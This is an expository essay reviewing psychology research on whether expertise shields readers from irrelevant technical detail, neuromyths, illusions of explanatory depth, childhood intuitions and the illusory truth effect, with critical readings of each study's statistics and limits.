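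Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation over the one without it, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

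| Field of degree | People | Advantage from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation clearly raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities, social science and education. Eriksson reports no such effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, but only 16 people had degrees in medicine, and the interval for that group includes an effect larger than the one in the humanities. The evidence is firmer that the effect was smaller in mathematics and science than in the humanities and social science. The difference was 7.9 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 14.3.

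Experience reading research did not protect people as a relevant degree did. The effect was at least as strong among people who said they had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. If practice in reading papers taught people to notice irrelevant material of any kind, one would expect the effect to be weaker in the more experienced group.

The experiment also helps to separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the science behind the irrelevant detail. Both abstracts were social science, so they were closer to the social scientists' field than to that of the engineers and physicists. Yet it was the engineers and physicists who ignored the equation. On this evidence, recognising that the detail is irrelevant matters more than knowing the topic.

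That fits the gap account but seems to conflict with the results for Diekmann and colleagues' personnel experts, who resisted neuroscience without particular training in it. The conflict may not be real, because Eriksson put the humanities and social science in one category, which includes art historians as well as sociologists. Few of the 84 people in it can have specialized in food sharing or employment discrimination. A sociologist who studies hiring might have questioned what sequential effects had to do with her subject.

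Another reason for caution is that only 12% of the participants had a doctorate, so most were not researchers. Eriksson also points out that he didn't test whether mathematical skill explained the difference. People with science degrees may see so many equations that one more makes no impression, whether or not they understand it. Their ratings are compatible with that. A reader who noticed that the equation had undefined symbols and no connection to the study might reasonably take off several points. On average the scientists took off about one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the mathematics probably didn't impress them, but we can't conclude that they recognised it as nonsense.

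### Short courses and myths about the brain

A single course may not protect readers, even if an advanced degree does. In a 2008 paper, Weisberg and colleagues tested 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class at the beginning and end of the semester. The course made no detectable difference, and irrelevant neuroscience still raised the students' ratings of circular explanations.

The comparison had no control group, but that matters less than usual because the students showed no improvement that practice could explain. The small sample is a bigger problem. With 22 students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The semester could have made the students moderately less susceptible, and the experiment could have missed it.

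The Turkish medical students in *The seductive allure effect extends from neuroscientific to psychoanalytic explanations* also had some relevant training, and irrelevant detail still swayed them. This result is more telling because the detail came after the explanation, so it couldn't hide the circularity by interrupting it, as the 2008 wording may have done. The students also rated credibility, and neuroscience usually has more effect on ratings of satisfaction.

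Research on teachers found a similar pattern for a different kind of error. Dekker, Lee and colleagues surveyed 242 teachers in Britain and the Netherlands who were interested in the neuroscience of learning (*Neuromyths in Education*, 2012). Of the survey's 32 statements about the brain, 15 were popular myths, such as the claim that people learn better when taught in their preferred "learning style". On average, teachers believed 49% of the myths. Teachers who scored higher on the other statements, which tested general knowledge of the brain, tended to believe more of the myths.

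Learning about the brain did not necessarily make the teachers more gullible. They could answer "don't know", and more confident teachers, who used that option less, would have scored higher on general knowledge and also accepted more myths. Interest could have had the same effect, because people who read a lot of popular writing about the brain come across both facts and myths. Either way, the teachers' knowledge was not enough to help them tell facts from myths.

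More training does seem to help. In *Dispelling the Myth* (2017), Macdonald, Germine and colleagues gave a version of the same survey to 3,045 members of the public, 598 educators and 234 people who had taken many university courses on the brain. The public accepted 68% of the myths, the educators 56% and the people with neuroscience training 46%. Together with the earlier survey, this suggests that knowing scattered facts about the brain does little to protect teachers from the myths, while sustained study reduces belief in them by about a third compared with the public.

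Even so, the group that had studied the most neuroscience still accepted nearly half of the myths. In all three groups, the two most commonly believed myths were about learning styles and dyslexia. Both are partly claims about teaching and reading, which a course on neurons and brain anatomy may not cover. Neuroscience students who judge these claims may therefore be further outside their field than the word "neuromyth" suggests.

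None of these studies establishes how much training a reader needs to be protected, but they make it unlikely that an introductory course gives anything like a specialist's resistance. People who move into a new field have often taken at most an introductory course in it.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The most famous demonstration that professionals will enjoy nonsense outside their field is also one of the weakest. In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, gave him an impressive false biography and had him lecture as "Dr Fox" on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. According to Armstrong (1980), he gave the talk three times, to a total of 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. It consisted of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. The listeners called it clear and stimulating,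 and none realised it was nonsense. Nine said they had read his publications, according to *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014).

The experiment had no control group. Nobody heard the same actor give a sensible lecture, or a dull speaker deliver the same nonsense, so the ratings can't show how much the audience cared about content. The questionnaire offered only yes or no answers, which makes people more likely to agree with whatever they read. The audience was also only partly outside its field, because some psychiatrists know a good deal about educating physicians, even if they may know no game theory.

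Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad later repeated the study with university students and the original film. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), they report that students in every sample liked the lecture, including when the questions were reversed, when a note warned them about the tendency to agree, and when nobody introduced Dr Fox as a world authority. According to Kurtz, even graduate students who had studied game theory rated Dr Fox favourably.

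Peer and Babad also asked the students whether they had learned anything, a question missing from the 1973 questionnaire, and almost all of them said no. They had enjoyed an entertaining speaker and knew that he had taught them nothing, which isn't a mistake. With that answer, the result above doesn't count against the idea that training protects people in their own field. The professionals of 1973 might also have said that they learned nothing if asked, although nine of them remembered reading his work, which suggests that some were less clear-headed.

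A more worrying result comes from a controlled experiment described in Discover, in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in liveliness and content, then rated them and took a 26-item test. Students learned more from lectures with more content, and also from livelier ones. Their ratings reflected the amount of content when the delivery was dull but not when it was lively, although their test scores still differed between full and thin lectures.

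## Why experts overestimate how well they can explain

Readers can overrate how well they could explain something, much as students who enjoy a lively lecture can overrate its content. A biologist who believes she could explain how muscles contract has little reason to check whether a paragraph on the subject explains it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) takes up the psychologist Frank Keil's suggestion that the feeling of understanding works partly as a signal that people know enough to stop looking. People need some such signal because understanding anything completely would take far too long. But if the feeling comes too early in an expert's own field, she will stop checking the explanations she is best equipped to judge.

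### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Keil built the standard test of this feeling in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski describe the procedure:

1. The researchers taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
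3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, in which each step had to cause the next, and then rated their original understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and rated themselves again. (For a zipper, such a question might be why the teeth come apart behind a worn slider.)
5. They read a short expert explanation and rated their original understanding once more in the light of it.

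Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell sharply along the way, and many were shocked by how little they knew. The usual interpretation is that trying to explain something exposes gaps that people overlooked when they first rated themselves. For example, someone might rate her understanding of zippers a 5, write that the slider joins the teeth, find that she can't say how, and lower her rating to a 3.

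The drop in an expert's rating measures how much her opinion of her own understanding changed, not how much she understands. Suppose a biologist lowers her rating for muscle contraction from 6 to 4, while an accountant lowers his from 2 to 1. The biologist had the bigger illusion, but she still understands muscles far better than he does. The second rating may also be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare it with the written explanation.

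### What else could lower the rating

People may interpret the question differently in the two ratings. Those who confuse using a sewing machine with understanding it may not realise until the writing task that the researchers want a causal chain. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raise a similar objection, that people may judge one kind of knowledge before explaining and another afterwards. People also rate their understanding lower when the question is explicitly about mechanism, according to the title of *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*.

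Rating anything twice may also lower the second rating. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, examined both possibilities in three online experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated their understanding of six things from 1 to 7, explained one, and rated all six again. The first two experiments used only devices, including zippers, helicopters and quartz watches. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions, about immigration and trade with China.

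From the second experiment on, the researchers told participants before the first rating that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next. They also added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average rating fell.

| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they didn't explain | Control group |
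|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings dropped by about the same amount in the first and second experiments, even though the second had clearer instructions, so a shift in meaning is probably not the main cause. The other results fit the usual interpretation less well. People who had explained nothing also lowered their ratings, perhaps because they took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. People who had tried to explain a zipper lost at least as much confidence about helicopters as about zippers.

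After people explained something, their ratings of that same thing fell by 0.17 of a point more than the control group's in the second experiment and 0.06 more in the third. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, run from about −0.02 to 0.36 and from −0.19 to 0.31, so both include zero. Meyers and colleagues report the first difference as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. There is firmer evidence that explaining one thing lowers people's confidence about others, which fell by about a quarter of a point more than the control group's in both experiments.

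The explanation groups also ended up smaller than the control groups, 156 people against 172 and then 119 against 145. Some people probably quit when they saw they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been more inclined to reflect on what they knew.

Average ratings of understanding can drop only slightly even when people are correcting their self-assessments, because some discover that they can explain the thing after all and raise their ratings. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that topic higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower.

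*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a 2024 University of Waterloo thesis, used ChatGPT to grade people's written explanations. Those whose explanations fell furthest short of their first rating of their own understanding also lowered that rating the most, but only for the topic they had explained. Part of this correlation may be built in, because the shortfall and the drop are both measured from the first rating, so anyone who happens to rate themselves too highly at first will tend to show a large shortfall and a large drop. Still, the result supports the thesis's conclusion that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their understanding of that topic and also makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most others.

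The thesis also found that participants showed no illusion when the list included everyday procedures alongside the usual items. Studies without a control group or a mixed list of topics, including studies of experts, could therefore easily overstate how much people overrate themselves.

The general loss of confidence may be useful. In earlier work from the same laboratory, people tried and failed to explain something, then learned what either economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. Their opinions moved further towards the economists', even when they had failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. A scientist about to read outside her field might benefit from a similar exercise, though Meyers and colleagues suspect the effect doesn't last long.

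### What graduates forget

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked whether people who know more about a subject are better at judging how well they can explain it. They found that expertise generally made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of things, but the experts were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they wrote full explanations.

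The first of the three experiments concerned "passive expertise", meaning knowledge of topics that are merely familiar. More educated people assessed themselves accurately on these topics. In the second experiment, educated people overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their college major.

This contrast partly addresses the problems that Meyers and colleagues found. If people had lowered their ratings only because they were asked twice, or because writing anything difficult is humbling, the more educated participants should have lowered theirs on familiar topics too. But the contrast doesn't rule these problems out, because the two results come from separate experiments and people probably start with higher ratings for their major, which leaves more room for those ratings to fall.

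Fisher and Keil concluded from their third experiment that experts overestimate how well they can explain because of forgetting. A graduate who took physiology ten years ago may remember that calcium sets off muscle contraction. She once knew the next steps: calcium binds to a protein called troponin, which moves another protein, tropomyosin, away from the sites where the muscle's filaments grip each other and pull. If she has forgotten those steps, she doesn't notice that they are missing. She remembers having understood muscles, and mistakes that for understanding them now. An equally educated person who never studied physiology has no such memory to mislead him.

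Pride or a sense of duty could produce the same pattern. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market, apparently because they thought inflation was more desirable to know about. A biology graduate may likewise feel that she ought to be able to explain muscles. If forgetting causes the overestimation, it should be small on the day of the final exam and grow over the following years, whereas a sense of duty could inflate ratings from the start.

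Time matters even more when we use college majors to draw conclusions about working researchers. A physiologist who measures calcium in heart muscle every week is unlikely to forget what it does, and her colleagues will correct her if she gets it wrong. But her field is much wider than her project. She may be close to the graduate's position on the kidney, having studied it thoroughly once and not explained it to anyone since. Being a physiologist also gives her a reason to believe she knows it.

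If forgetting is the cause, researchers should judge accurately how well they can explain their current work but overestimate how well they can explain the rest of their discipline. Fisher and Keil's results are compatible with this, but a study of people's college majors can't confirm it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites their paper as evidence that the illusion affects "expert adults", but that term overstates the expertise of people explaining their old major. A proper test would ask researchers to explain topics from their present project, from courses they took years ago and from fields they never studied, and have independent judges mark the answers.

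Overrating one's own explanations is also different from overrating somebody else's. Forgetting might make specialists more likely to overrate their own without affecting how they judge other people's. Väth and colleagues found that some academics gave high marks to circular explanations, but they did not ask the academics to explain anything themselves.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

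An expert may also overestimate her knowledge simply because she thinks of herself as an expert. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the made-up financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same was true within other subjects, such as biology, and the pattern held even when people were warned that some of the terms were fictitious.

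The last study makes it less likely that this correlation exists only because boastful people boast about everything. The researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. According to MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), the easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist. An easy quiz teaches very little geography, so feeling more expert probably caused the additional false claims.

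These participants were mostly self-appointed experts, so the study doesn't show what real training does. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) examined this in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and found that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while people who merely saw themselves as experts were more likely to. Real expertise also protected people more when they thought highly of their own expertise.

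Training usually gives people both knowledge and a higher opinion of themselves, and this evidence suggests that the two have opposite effects. The net effect may be worst early in training. *Learning More Than You Can Know* found that introductory education leads people to overestimate what they know, which fits the evidence that a single course does little to protect readers from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience.

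The protection that Atir and colleagues found seems to conflict with Fisher and Keil's curse of expertise, but the two studies used different tasks. A person who knows nearly every term in her field will notice one she has never seen, but nothing similar alerts her when she has forgotten a step in a familiar mechanism. We might therefore expect an expert to be good at catching invented jargon but worse at noticing when a writer uses the right words and leaves out how the process works.

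### Why research may not cure the illusion

Scientists explain things for a living, so practice might be expected to make them better judges of their own explanations. Ylikoski doubts that it does. He starts from four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion in ordinary people:

- People confuse what they could work out with the object in front of them with what they carry in their heads.
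- They grasp what a part does, such as a car's brakes, and feel that they also understand the brake lines and pads.
- An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to check in advance whether one could reach it.
- They rarely produce explanations, so they have little record of past failures.

Scientists produce more explanations than most people, but Ylikoski points out that these receive little scrutiny. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, which are often left vague or implicit in the discussion section. Science students learn to explain by imitation, without formal instruction. Researchers working on unanswered questions also have no expert's answer to compare with their own, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did.

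The division of labour in science may also contribute to the illusion. Much of what a scientist would say "we" understand is understood by colleagues with different training, not by her. She can't use her own feeling of understanding to check what they know, and may have to judge them by reputation. Ylikoski offers all these ideas as hypotheses, without experiments on scientists, so they give us reasons to expect the illusion in science but don't show how large it is.

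Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, is less worried by the same facts. He notes recent arguments that scientists' understanding may not be so different from laypeople's, which is coarse and full of gaps. He thinks science works anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. A physiologist who can't explain the kidney can ask a colleague who can. This is a good reason to be optimistic about science, but less so about a scientist reading alone, who will ask for help only if she realises she needs it.

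### Whether to trust the feeling of understanding

If the feeling of understanding is wrong this often, perhaps scientists should ignore it. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling comes partly from overconfidence and is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. A wrong theory can feel as illuminating as a right one to the people who believe it.

Ylikoski thinks Trout chose the wrong evidence. Trout cited no studies of explanation and relied on the idea that people are overconfident in general, which critics have attacked on theoretical and methodological grounds. Rozenblit and Keil's illusion is more specific, because it mainly concerns mechanisms, not facts or procedures. Later experiments make this distinction less clear. Failing to explain a zipper made people doubt their knowledge of snow, and Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could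 therefore be a form of general overconfidence after all.

Ylikoski also keeps the notion of understanding, which Trout gives up. He treats understanding as an ability, mainly the ability to say correctly what would have happened if something had been different. On this view, the feeling of understanding is a fallible sign of that ability, much as feeling fit is of being able to run ten kilometres.

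Stephen Grimm argues that the feeling that an explanation is right can be reliable in people whose background beliefs are accurate, because an explanation tends to feel right when it fits what a person already believes about how the world works. If Grimm is right, good training in a field should make the feeling more reliable there, because it replaces false background beliefs with true ones. But the training would not help a reader who applies those beliefs to a field where they are false, and she would feel just as sure.

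Henk de Regt's reply to Trout emphasizes skill. He argues that scientists can't build explanations from a theory unless they find it intelligible, meaning that they can work with it, for example by seeing roughly what it predicts without doing the full calculation. This answers Trout's attack on understanding without requiring much trust in the feeling of understanding. A physicist who can describe roughly what a gas will do when heated has shown that she understands the theory, whether or not she feels that she does.

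None of these philosophers treats the feeling of understanding as proof, and Trout's case against anyone who would is strong. But he doesn't show that the feeling is equally unreliable in everyone. How much to trust it depends on what a person has learned and how.

### When training should make the feeling reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered the broader question of when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition, and Klein for studying experts, such as firefighters, whose intuitions often work. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, and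 their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Many scientific mechanisms easily meet the first condition. Muscles, for example, contract in much the same way every time. The second condition is harder to meet because people get feedback on their explanations much less often than on their actions. An electrician who misunderstands a circuit finds out when the light stays off, but a physiologist who publishes a vague account of a mechanism may never find out, and philosophers may get even less correction.

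Feedback on results is not enough either. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, had to work out which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. His calculation and answer were correct, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Throwing the dice thousands of times would have confirmed his answer and left him just as satisfied with his explanation.

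Changing the problem would have exposed the mistake. Ylikoski's definition is useful here because an explanation that identifies the real cause should also let a researcher predict what happens when that cause changes. If she often predicts the effect of altering one part of a system and then alters it, she gets feedback on her explanation as well as her result, and her feeling of understanding should become more reliable for that system. She gets much less of this feedback if she only fits models to existing data, even if the models predict well. Shiffrin and colleagues warn that successful prediction tends to strengthen the illusion of understanding.

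Nobody had tested such training when Ylikoski wrote. He thought that explaining things more often and more explicitly might help, but he noted that, according to research on reading comprehension, people do not easily learn to judge how well they have understood a text. Readers rarely get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because someone who misses a gap in an argument can usually keep reading without discovering the mistake.

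## When experts fail to use what they know

A graduate who has forgotten how calcium makes a muscle contract lacks the knowledge to judge an explanation of it. Other readers still have the knowledge but don't use it. A botanist knows that moss is alive, but if she has to answer quickly, she may hesitate over moss when she wouldn't over a mouse, and she may occasionally give the wrong answer.

Psychologists offer two main explanations for such lapses. A reader may not recall the fact that refutes a claim, because the claim feels familiar and nothing prompts her to search her memory. Or an intuitive answer left over from childhood may come to mind before the scientific one, so that she has to override it. Either way, an argument could mislead someone who would easily refute it in an exam.

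Most of the experiments record how long people take to answer, how often they are wrong, or both. Wrong answers are the more serious finding, because a reader who hesitates for half a second and then answers correctly has lost almost nothing.

### Biologists and plants

Young children tend to say that rivers and moving machines are alive and that plants are not. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, looked for traces of these beliefs in adults by having them quickly classify things as living or nonliving. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with natural objects than with manufactured ones, and with things that move than with things that don't.

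The researchers then gave the task to university biology professors. The professors also found plants harder than animals, though the difference was significantly smaller than among the students. They showed no detectable advantage with nonliving things. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, they were not much better than undergraduates at classifying clouds and rivers.

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, describe the professors as both slower and less accurate with plants. The professors surely knew that plants are alive, so their mistakes are a clear case of people failing to use what they know.

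One would expect this uneven advantage if training helps only with what it covers. Biologists spend years treating plants as organisms but get no special practice at deciding that a river isn't one. However, professors also differ from undergraduates in age and original interest in biology, so training may not fully explain the smaller gap.

It's also not certain that childhood beliefs cause the hesitation. People are generally slower to recognise untypical members of a category, such as penguins among birds, and nobody concludes from this that they once believed penguins weren't birds. Animals may simply be more typical living things than plants. The childhood explanation accounts better for the hesitation over nonliving things, because it predicts trouble with exactly the ones that children call alive.

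### Two hundred statements about science

Shtulman and Valcarcel used the same approach across ten subjects. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. Intuition and science give the same answer for half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," and conflicting answers for the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth." The researchers matched the two halves for grammar and approximate length. The table shows the results for six of the subjects.

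| Subject | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s |

Across all ten subjects, students took an average of 3.77 seconds when intuition and science conflicted and 3.32 seconds when the two agreed. The delays in mechanics and inheritance were not statistically significant.

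Many of the wrong answers probably reflect ignorance. Guessing would have produced the 50% score in mechanics, and many students never learn the scientific account of motion. The correct answers are better evidence that old intuitions persist, because students who gave them were still slower on the conflicting statements in nine of the ten subjects. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, though, so the delay is most convincing in a subject such as fractions, where students mostly knew the material.

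Experts might also struggle with a few statements because of how much they know, rather than because of a childhood theory. The researchers scored "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists of hot gas and often glowing soot, which a chemist could reasonably call matter.

The better-known version of this experiment appeared in *Cognition* in 2012 as "Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions", a title that summarizes its conclusion. Shtulman and Valcarcel gave 150 students 200 such statements, Scientific American reported. Students who correctly judged that the Earth orbits the sun took longer to do so than to judge that the moon orbits the Earth.

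Neither experiment tested experts. In the earlier one, only nine of the 65 students were majoring in a natural science or planning to, and the average student had taken 2.2 college courses in science or mathematics. Students in the later one had taken more than three, according to Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*. These results show that ordinary schooling leaves some intuitions in place, but not what happens to them after ten years of research.

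There is weak evidence that physicists sometimes fail to use what they know. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which expert physicists watched moving objects vanish and then had to recall where the objects had last been. They tended to remember the objects as further along, on a path that fits the pre-Newtonian idea that a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out. But a physicist could misremember an object's position without being any more likely to misjudge a claim about mechanics.

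### Purposes in nature

Some false explanations are teleological, meaning that they appeal to a purpose, as in "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink." Young children like these explanations. Most educated adults reject them, but Shtulman and Valcarcel cite research in which undergraduates accepted more of them when they had to answer quickly. In other research, people with Alzheimer's disease accepted them while healthy people of the same age did not. Both results suggest that education suppresses the preference without removing it.

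Physical scientists ought to be the hardest people to mislead with explanations that appeal to purpose, because their fields explicitly reject such explanations of natural events. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, either at speed or with no time limit. Undergraduates did the same task, as did members of the public of about the same age as the scientists.

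All three groups, including the scientists, accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when they had to hurry. The hurried scientists stayed highly accurate on the control statements, so general carelessness doesn't explain their errors. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than the other two groups.

Kelemen and her colleagues concluded from a follow-up study that specialised scientific training was no better at reducing the tendency to accept these explanations than a long education in the humanities. The humanities academics in the study also accepted more of them under time pressure, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. They accepted fewer than college students did, and no more than the physical scientists.

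Comparing scientists with other academics is more useful than comparing professors with students, because both groups of academics had many years of education but only the scientists had studied the physical world. If knowing physics or chemistry protected people from bad explanations of natural events, the scientists should have done better than the other academics. The two groups did about equally well, so the scientists' lead over the public can't be credited to their scientific training, although a modest advantage over the other academics could have gone unnoticed.

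A hurried reader may also have read some of the sentences loosely. Rain does give plants and animals water to drink, and someone with only a few seconds might respond to that fact and miss the claim that it is why rain exists. She would then have misread the explanation rather than reverted to a childish view of nature. The two mistakes could have the same result when an expert reviews a paper, but rereading the sentence would correct only the misreading.

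### Whether more time would help

Experts rarely read arguments under time pressure, so these experiments may be a poor guide to how they judge a paper over an afternoon. A half-second delay in rejecting an intuition certainly doesn't matter to someone who spends an hour on an argument.

The objection also succeeds against part of the result on explanations by purpose. Kelemen and colleagues measured how many more false explanations people accepted when they were rushed, so by definition there is no such increase when they have time. Similarly, there is no reason to think that a biology professor who had a minute to decide would classify a tree as nonliving.

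But readers also leave claims unchecked for reasons other than a deadline. A referee can't check every sentence of a 40-page manuscript, so she will probably concentrate on the ones that seem wrong, and a claim that agrees with an old intuition may not seem wrong. None of these experiments tested this, because they all asked people to judge isolated statements one after another.

There is better evidence that explanatory allure persists without a deadline. Participants in the online study by Väth and colleagues had no stated time limit, yet irrelevant neuroscience still swayed the less expert ones. But nothing depended on their ratings, so they had no reason to care. An expert deciding whether to build her next project on an explanation would presumably read it more critically.

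### Repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and people then tend to judge it as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They used to assume that it worked only on people who didn't know the answer, so repeating "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" would not persuade someone who knew it was the Pacific.

Fazio and colleagues tested that assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Participants read a series of statements, then judged whether those statements and some new ones were true. Some statements contradicted facts that most people know, and one experiment ended with a test of what each participant knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer.

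The researchers also tried to work out whether people consult their knowledge or their feeling of ease first. Take someone who has learned that a statement is false. Let *r* be the chance that she retrieves this knowledge, *f* the chance that she relies on how easy the statement feels, and *g* the chance that she says "true" when she has to guess. The chance that she calls the statement true depends on the order:

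- Knowledge first: (1 − *r*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*]
- Ease first: *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*) × *g*

Suppose that *r* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.5, and that repetition raises *f* from 0.1 to 0.2. If she consults her knowledge first, her chance of error rises from 5.5% to 6%. If she goes by ease first, it rises from 14.5% to 24%. Repetition therefore has little effect on an expert who reliably remembers the relevant facts, as long as she consults them first. If she goes by ease first, her knowledge doesn't help her when a statement feels easy.

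Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second model better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenged this conclusion. It reanalysed seven data sets from six papers, including the original, and allowed for the likelihood that people recognise a true statement more easily than they refute a false one. With that change, the two models fitted the data about equally well.

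Two new experiments, with 324 people in total, distinguished better between the models. The first included false statements so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on the implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well.

In the second experiment, people read a hint before each statement. For example, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, then judge whether a helicopter is "an airplane without an engine". Relevant hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't detectably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the other model, but this time it didn't fit well either.

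These results suggest that experts' knowledge can protect them when they retrieve it, but not completely. Even then, repetition had a small effect on statements that almost everyone knew to be false. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) found that older adults relied on what they knew even when a false statement felt easy to process, perhaps because a lifetime of general knowledge makes the relevant facts easier to find. A specialist's knowledge of her own field might work in the same way.

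That remains a guess, because the participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public judging general knowledge. Unlike someone who just knows which ocean is the largest, a trained oceanographer has many connected facts that could expose a false claim, and she uses them every week. But she also hears the same claims repeatedly from colleagues, including some at the edge of her subject that nobody has checked.

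Slow reading alone probably doesn't remove the effect. People in the experiment with implausible statements had about 25 minutes to rate how interesting 60 statements were, judge the truth of 120 and do some puzzles. That allowed at most about eight seconds per statement, which is too short for careful study but long enough to read without rushing. Henderson, Simons and Barr, in *The trajectory of truth*, also found that the effect was smaller but still present a month after people first read the statements.

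Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it does help. In research described by The Psychologist, this protected people from the later effect of repetition, but only if they already had the relevant knowledge. It did not help with obscure claims, such as the false statement that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. Experts therefore have an advantage in their own field if they ask whether a claim is true, but a specialist who skims an abstract for its topic may not do so.

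### Reading and writing generalisations

Scientists' caution about sweeping generalisations lets us test whether training changes how people read when they have no time limit. Peters and colleagues compared ratings of the same conclusions in different wordings, which helps to show whether scientists mentally add "some" to a generalisation that lacks it or just rate every conclusion lower.

Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how widely the conclusions applied. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from laypeople's. The figures for the past tense and for hedged wording combine the published coefficients.

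| Group | People | Bare generalisation | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 136 | −0.32 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| Biomedical researchers | 65 | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.60 |
| Other scientists | 20 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.49 |
| Other experts, such as humanities scholars | 19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Changing a bare generalisation to the past tense lowered scientists' ratings much more than it lowered laypeople's. The researchers had predicted that wording would affect scientists less. If scientists had simply marked everything down, the gap between the two groups would have been about the same in every column. If they had mentally added "some" to a bare generalisation, making it more cautious would hardly have changed their ratings.

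Peters and colleagues interpret this as vigilance. In their view, scientists notice that "statins reduce" is a broader claim than "statins reduced", and they avoid generalizing a report about one group of patients to everyone, which laypeople tend to do.

A less flattering interpretation is that scientists were more susceptible to wording than laypeople were. An author's choice of tense doesn't change which patients a drug works in, so it shouldn't affect a reader's estimate of how far a finding really extends. But the questionnaire didn't clearly separate how much a sentence claims from how much of the claim is true, so people may have rated either.

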